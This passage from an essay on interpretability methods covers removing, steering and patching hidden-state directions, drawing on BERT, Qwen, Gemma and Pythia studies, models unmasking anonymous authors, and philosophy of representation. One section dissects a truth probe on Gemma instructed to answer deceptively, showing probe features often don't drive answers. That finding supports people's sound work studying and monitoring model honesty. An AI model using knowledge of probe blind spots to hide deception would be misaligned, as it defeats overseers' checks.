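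These networks were older designs than the transformers behind current language models. The conclusion should apply at least as strongly to transformers, because the injectivity theorem implies that the last token's state almost always determines the whole prompt, including details that never affect the output.

### Removing, adding and swapping

In each kind of intervention, the researcher runs the model up to a chosen layer, replaces a hidden state h with an altered state h′, and then runs the remaining layers. Let ŵ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1.

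To remove a direction, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (ŵ·h) ŵ

Every prompt then has the same position along ŵ, so a probe that uses only this direction can do no better than guess. If the output gets worse, the model may have depended on the information.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + α ŵ

Here α sets the strength and sign of the push. If pushing hidden states towards "French" makes the model write French, the later layers respond to that direction.

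Swapping, usually called activation patching, needs no direction. The researcher saves the state from a donor prompt and inserts it at the same layer while the model processes a target prompt:

h′(target) = h(donor)

The swap inserts a state that the model computed for the donor prompt, whereas strong steering can create states unlike any the model normally computes. But the swap also carries over everything else the state encodes about the donor prompt, so the donor and target prompts should differ as little as possible beyond the property being tested.

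Removal and steering can also change properties other than the one being tested. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state records an author's style and the second records whether a scene is set in a city. If one author mostly writes about cities, a probe for authorship may use both coordinates, with ŵ = (0.6, 0.8). For the state h = (2, 1), ŵ·h is 2, so removal gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which changes the sign of the second coordinate. If the model now continues the passage differently, the cause may be the loss of the setting rather than the style.

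### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's hidden states to test which ones it needs for predicting words. Removing one direction is seldom enough, because a new probe can often find the property again in what remains. They therefore trained a linear SVM, removed its directions, trained another on the altered states, and repeated this until the newest SVM's accuracy was at most one percentage point above that of always guessing the most common class.

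As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. The results were as follows:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
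| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that the removed directions matter for predicting words. Probes also detected the start and end of phrases quite well, yet removing that information did no harm. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the removal left only 30 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

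Elazar and colleagues report that, across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction. Six properties are too few to establish a lack of correlation, but a single property that a probe can read and that is unimportant for word prediction is enough to show that inferring importance from probe accuracy can fail.

Even that finding depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in this experiment. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Random removal left accuracy at 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when predicting a hidden word.

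The main objection to the method is that removing a property also damages features correlated with it, as in the city scenes example. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving the model the true labels in extra coordinates and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7% for fine parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must have destroyed other information too.

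A full recovery in accuracy is weaker evidence that nothing else was lost. With coarse parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, above its original level, because the true label is a strong hint about the word. That hint could hide damage to other features. The problem would be worse for authorship, because the directions that separate two novelists' passages also separate their characters, places and plots, and no short list of labels could restore all of those.

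### Steering the language of the output

Since probes identify a text's language almost perfectly, it is a natural property to test by intervention. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran 20,000 pairs of translated sentences through Qwen 3.5-2B, computed the 150 largest principal components at each layer, and chose the component that separated the two languages best. With d as that direction and Δ as the average distance between the languages along it, the intervention was

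h′ = h + αΔ d

so α = 1 moves a state by the average gap between the languages.

When steered toward Chinese at layer 18 of 24 with α = 5, the model replied to English prompts with 99.4% Chinese characters. A random vector of the same length produced 2.7%. Steering in the other direction reduced the share of Chinese from 89% to 0.1%, while a random vector left it at 86.6%. At layer 17, a smaller α of 3 still gave 94.9% Chinese with little repetition. Steering also turned English replies into Spanish ones, so the effect does not depend on a change of script.

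Pushing along another of the 150 components would be a stricter control than pushing in a random direction. In a small Llama model, random pushes in the late layers changed the output language somewhat. But a general disturbance would be unlikely to make a model write fluent Chinese, and the gap in Qwen is very large.

Removing the direction had much less effect. For Chinese prompts, removing it at the early and middle layers did not reduce the share of Chinese in the output. Only removal at the last layer made a large difference, reducing the share to 17.6%, with most of the rest in English. At the earlier layers, the rest of the hidden state probably still identified the language, so later layers could recover it. A direction can therefore be enough to change the output without being necessary for it.

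Srivastav did not take the direction from a trained probe's weights, so the study doesn't show that every good language probe finds a direction that works. Language may also be an unusually favourable case, because almost every word a multilingual model writes depends on which language it is writing in.

### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

A probe's direction can combine features that influence the output with others that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took apart a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

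h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Each dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ, which is usually zero, is how active that feature is in this state. The probe's weighted sum is then approximately the sum of fᵢ(w·dᵢ), so the size of w·dᵢ measures how heavily the probe weights feature i. The features were also ranked by how much a small change in fᵢ would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False".

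The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though chance would give fewer than one. Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features by subtracting their contributions fᵢdᵢ from the hidden state. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

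The 27% is the top of the range the researchers report. When they repeated the experiment with five random seeds and sets of 23 features, the averages were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%. The shared features were also bound to have some advantage, because the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The result for the probe-only features is more informative. Removing them changed the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features, but changed fewer answers. Much of what this probe relied on therefore had little influence on the model's answers.

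This is partly because w·dᵢ does not depend on how active a feature is. Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features using both the probe's weights and the features' activity, and removing those features flipped 17.6% of answers. A probe can therefore help locate features that affect the output, but a large weight is not enough to identify them.

In one test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. Those features pushed the model towards answering "True", whether or not that was correct, so the changes did not make the model more honest.

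### When steering fails and swapping works

"John told Mary to leave" means that Mary is to leave, while "John promised Mary to leave" means that John is. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German and tested whether models could identify who was to leave. An instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters answered only 25% of questions about "promise" sentences correctly, where chance is 50%, but a linear probe on its hidden states reached 90%.

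They then steered the model at strengths from −5 to 5, along a direction taken either from the probe's weights or from a difference of means. Steering flipped none of the model's 18 wrong answers about "promise" sentences and none of its 14 correct answers about "told" sentences.

Lu and colleagues changed the model's answers by replacing hidden states in each target sentence with those from a donor sentence in the same language with the same kind of verb. At layer 26, donors that carried the correct interpretation repaired the model's answers 37 percentage points more often than donors that did not. This was the best layer for swapping, while the probe had worked best at layer 16. The gap was also ten layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, but the two layers nearly coincided in two models without instruction tuning.

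Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning moves the usable form of the information to later layers. That is possible, but they steered at the probe's layer and swapped at a range of later ones, so the comparison is uneven. Steering at layer 26 might also have worked. It is also uncertain which layer is best, because there were so few sentences.

Steering may also have failed because the probe had learned the wrong property. When Lu and colleagues held out each verb in turn, only the 14-billion-parameter model's probe kept its accuracy on new verbs. The probes on all the smaller models lost much of their accuracy on "promise" sentences, because they had partly learned to recognise verbs. A direction that distinguishes "promised" from "told" needn't affect which person the model identifies as leaving.

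### Readable early in training

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At eight points in training, Xun used a probe to try to predict a target variable, such as which answer format a prompt called for, from the hidden states. Xun also measured how well the model's output scores predicted that variable, and whether steering along the probe's direction changed those scores.

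The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model at the first point tested, after 1,000 training steps. The outputs improved much more slowly. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the end of training, after 143,000 steps. Information that a probe can use may therefore be present long before it has much effect on the output. But the information may not have come from training, because Xun tested no untrained model and random networks can do surprisingly well on such tasks.

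Steering had no significant effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. Of the five exceptions, four made the answers worse, all within the first 2,000 steps, and one made them better. With a threshold of two standard deviations, about two exceptions would occur by chance. The paper's subtitle describes representations that become readable "before they become causal", but steering along this direction hardly ever became effective, so the study can't measure the delay between the two.

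By the end of training, the largest model's outputs predicted the target variable well, so the relevant information must have reached them. The failure of steering therefore shows only that pushing along the probe's direction at that layer didn't change the answer, not that the model didn't use the information.

### What a null steering result shows

A direction that is good for reading a property can be useless for changing it, even when the model does use the property. Suppose s is +1 or −1 depending on a text's style, n is unrelated variation, and a hidden state has two coordinates:

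x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n

A probe with w = (1, −1) computes x₁ − x₂ = s, which is always right. Suppose the next layer computes x₁ + x₂ = s + 2n, so its result depends on the style. Steering along w adds α to x₁ and subtracts α from x₂, so the sum doesn't change. Removing the direction w doesn't change it either.

The probe uses the second coordinate only to cancel the noise in the first. The difference between the two class means points along (1, 0), and steering in that direction does change the sum. This is one reason to try a difference of means for steering, even when logistic regression gives a more accurate probe.

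Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, used a difference of means and still found no reliable effect from steering. They studied whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes gains and losses that exist only on paper from realised ones, a difference that affects how much risk people take. A direction built from 756 pairs of prompts separated the two in new prompts. Steering along it left the median bet unchanged at every strength, and the average bet rose slightly whichever way they steered.

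A positive control helps interpret such a result. Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether each outcome was realised or on paper, and steered it with a similar direction. The share of "realised" answers rose from 14.0% to 19.8% with a positive push and fell to 12.0% with a negative one. Because steering barely changed even these direct answers, the experiment can't show whether the model doesn't use this information when betting or the intervention was too weak to change its bets. The model's accuracy on the direct question was also close to chance, so it may make little use of this information for any purpose.

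If intervening on the probe's direction has no effect on the model's behaviour, that result applies only to the layer, token positions and intervention strengths tested. Other directions may carry the same information, and later layers may restore what the researcher changed. The evidence that a behaviour doesn't depend on the property is much stronger if the same intervention reliably changes the model's answer to a direct question about the property but leaves that behaviour unchanged.

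Strong steering can produce hidden states that no ordinary prompt would, so a change in the output shows how the later layers can respond rather than what they do with normal text. The evidence that the model normally uses the information the probe reads is stronger when moderate steering changes the output, removing that information has the expected opposite effect, and swapping hidden states between closely matched prompts gives results consistent with both.

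### Models that can name an author

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) reported that leading models can often identify a writer from a single text, without a list of candidates, writing samples or web access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 reviewers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

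A model might guess the author from the subject without recognising anyone's writing. To measure this, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers on language technology and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on each problem. A guess was correct if it was any of the paper's authors. The model succeeded for 12% of papers when given five keywords on the topic, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked to name the author, it succeeded for 76%.

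The full text adds 23 points, but that gain amounts to eight papers, and a full text contains more detail about methods and earlier work as well as more of the author's prose, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of style. Rewriting gives more direct evidence about style. When another model rewrote a set of private reviews to disguise their style while keeping the content, two models' accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. For short stories, one model's accuracy fell only from 18.6% to 15.8%, so it seems to have relied more on content there, or on aspects of style that survived the rewriting.

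These results show that some language models can use information about authorship in their output when asked for it. They don't show that any model uses the direction an authorship probe finds. Desai and colleagues examined outputs rather than hidden states, and outside researchers don't have the access they would need to probe the models that did best. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the one open-weight model in this part of the study, named only 5.4% of the conference reviewers.

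The models may also identify the author while reasoning rather than while reading the prompt. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. In such cases, the prompt's last-token state may contain the clues but not the author's identity in an easily readable form.

Testing whether a model uses what a probe reads to name authors would require intervening on an open model that can name them. If steering along the probe's "Woolf" direction made the model attribute neutral passages to Woolf, and steering by the same amount along directions for London settings or 1920s vocabulary did not, that would be some evidence that the direction represents authorship. A separate experiment would have to test whether the same direction affects how the model continues a passage when it hasn't been asked who wrote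 it.

### When decodable information is a representation

In 2023, the philosopher Harding proposed three conditions for a pattern of activity in a language model to represent a property. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) explain, the pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

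Ritchie and colleagues hold a similar view. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and has a role in the system because of that information. They don't accept that decoding information from brain activity shows that the brain represents it.

In one of their examples, researchers can decode the direction of motion from scans of the primary visual cortex better than from scans of an area called MT+, although most cells in MT+ respond to direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex do. Decoding therefore does not always work best in the place most specialised for the property. Something similar may be true of the syntax experiment, where the probe worked best ten layers earlier than the swaps did.

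Literary style meets the first condition, but so does every other feature of a text, because the hidden state almost always determines the whole prompt.

The evidence for the second condition is suggestive. When Mallavarapu and Gu shifted a model's hidden states as it wrote, the style of its text seemed to change. But they did not take the directions of these shifts from a probe for the style of novels, so the study doesn't establish that the information an authorship probe reads affects the style of the model's text.

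Harding's version ties use to a particular task. A model could use information about style when continuing a novel but not when summarising it, in which case it would represent style only for the first task. *Representation in large language models* objects that a general account should avoid this dependence on the task, but the dependence helps experimenters by making clear which output to measure.

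Ritchie and colleagues' phrase about the information a state carries also requires that the state affect the output because of that information. If steering towards Woolf makes a model write about London drawing rooms in flat, ordinary sentences, the direction affects the output through its information about settings, not style. Judges would need to compare the style of continuations on the same subject.

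The third condition, which is meant to let a representation explain mistakes as well as successes, is the most disputed. On one traditional view, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) attributes to the philosopher Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. Information in that sense can never be wrong, so either a representation must be more than information, or information must be defined in a weaker sense. *Representation in large language models* omits the condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* considers it redundant for its own purposes.

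A pastiche would be a good test. Suppose a skilled imitator writes a page in Woolf's style, the hidden state is close to those from her novels, and the model names her as the author. The state is correct if it represents only the style of the page, but if it represents who wrote the page, it is wrong and explains the model's mistake.

Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write Reddit comments in the style of particular users, given only a username and a subreddit, and then asked the same model who had written them. Of the 166 accounts that the model rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, it named the imitated user at least once for 74. This shows that a model can attribute an imitation to the person imitated, though the question asked for a human author, which made the imitated user a reasonable answer. The study did not include hidden states, so it can't show whether any internal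 state was wrong about the author.

It is harder to say what would count as misrepresenting style itself. A model might do so if its hidden state encodes a passage as Woolf-like when experienced readers agree that it isn't, and if the same state also leads the model to continue the passage in the wrong style.
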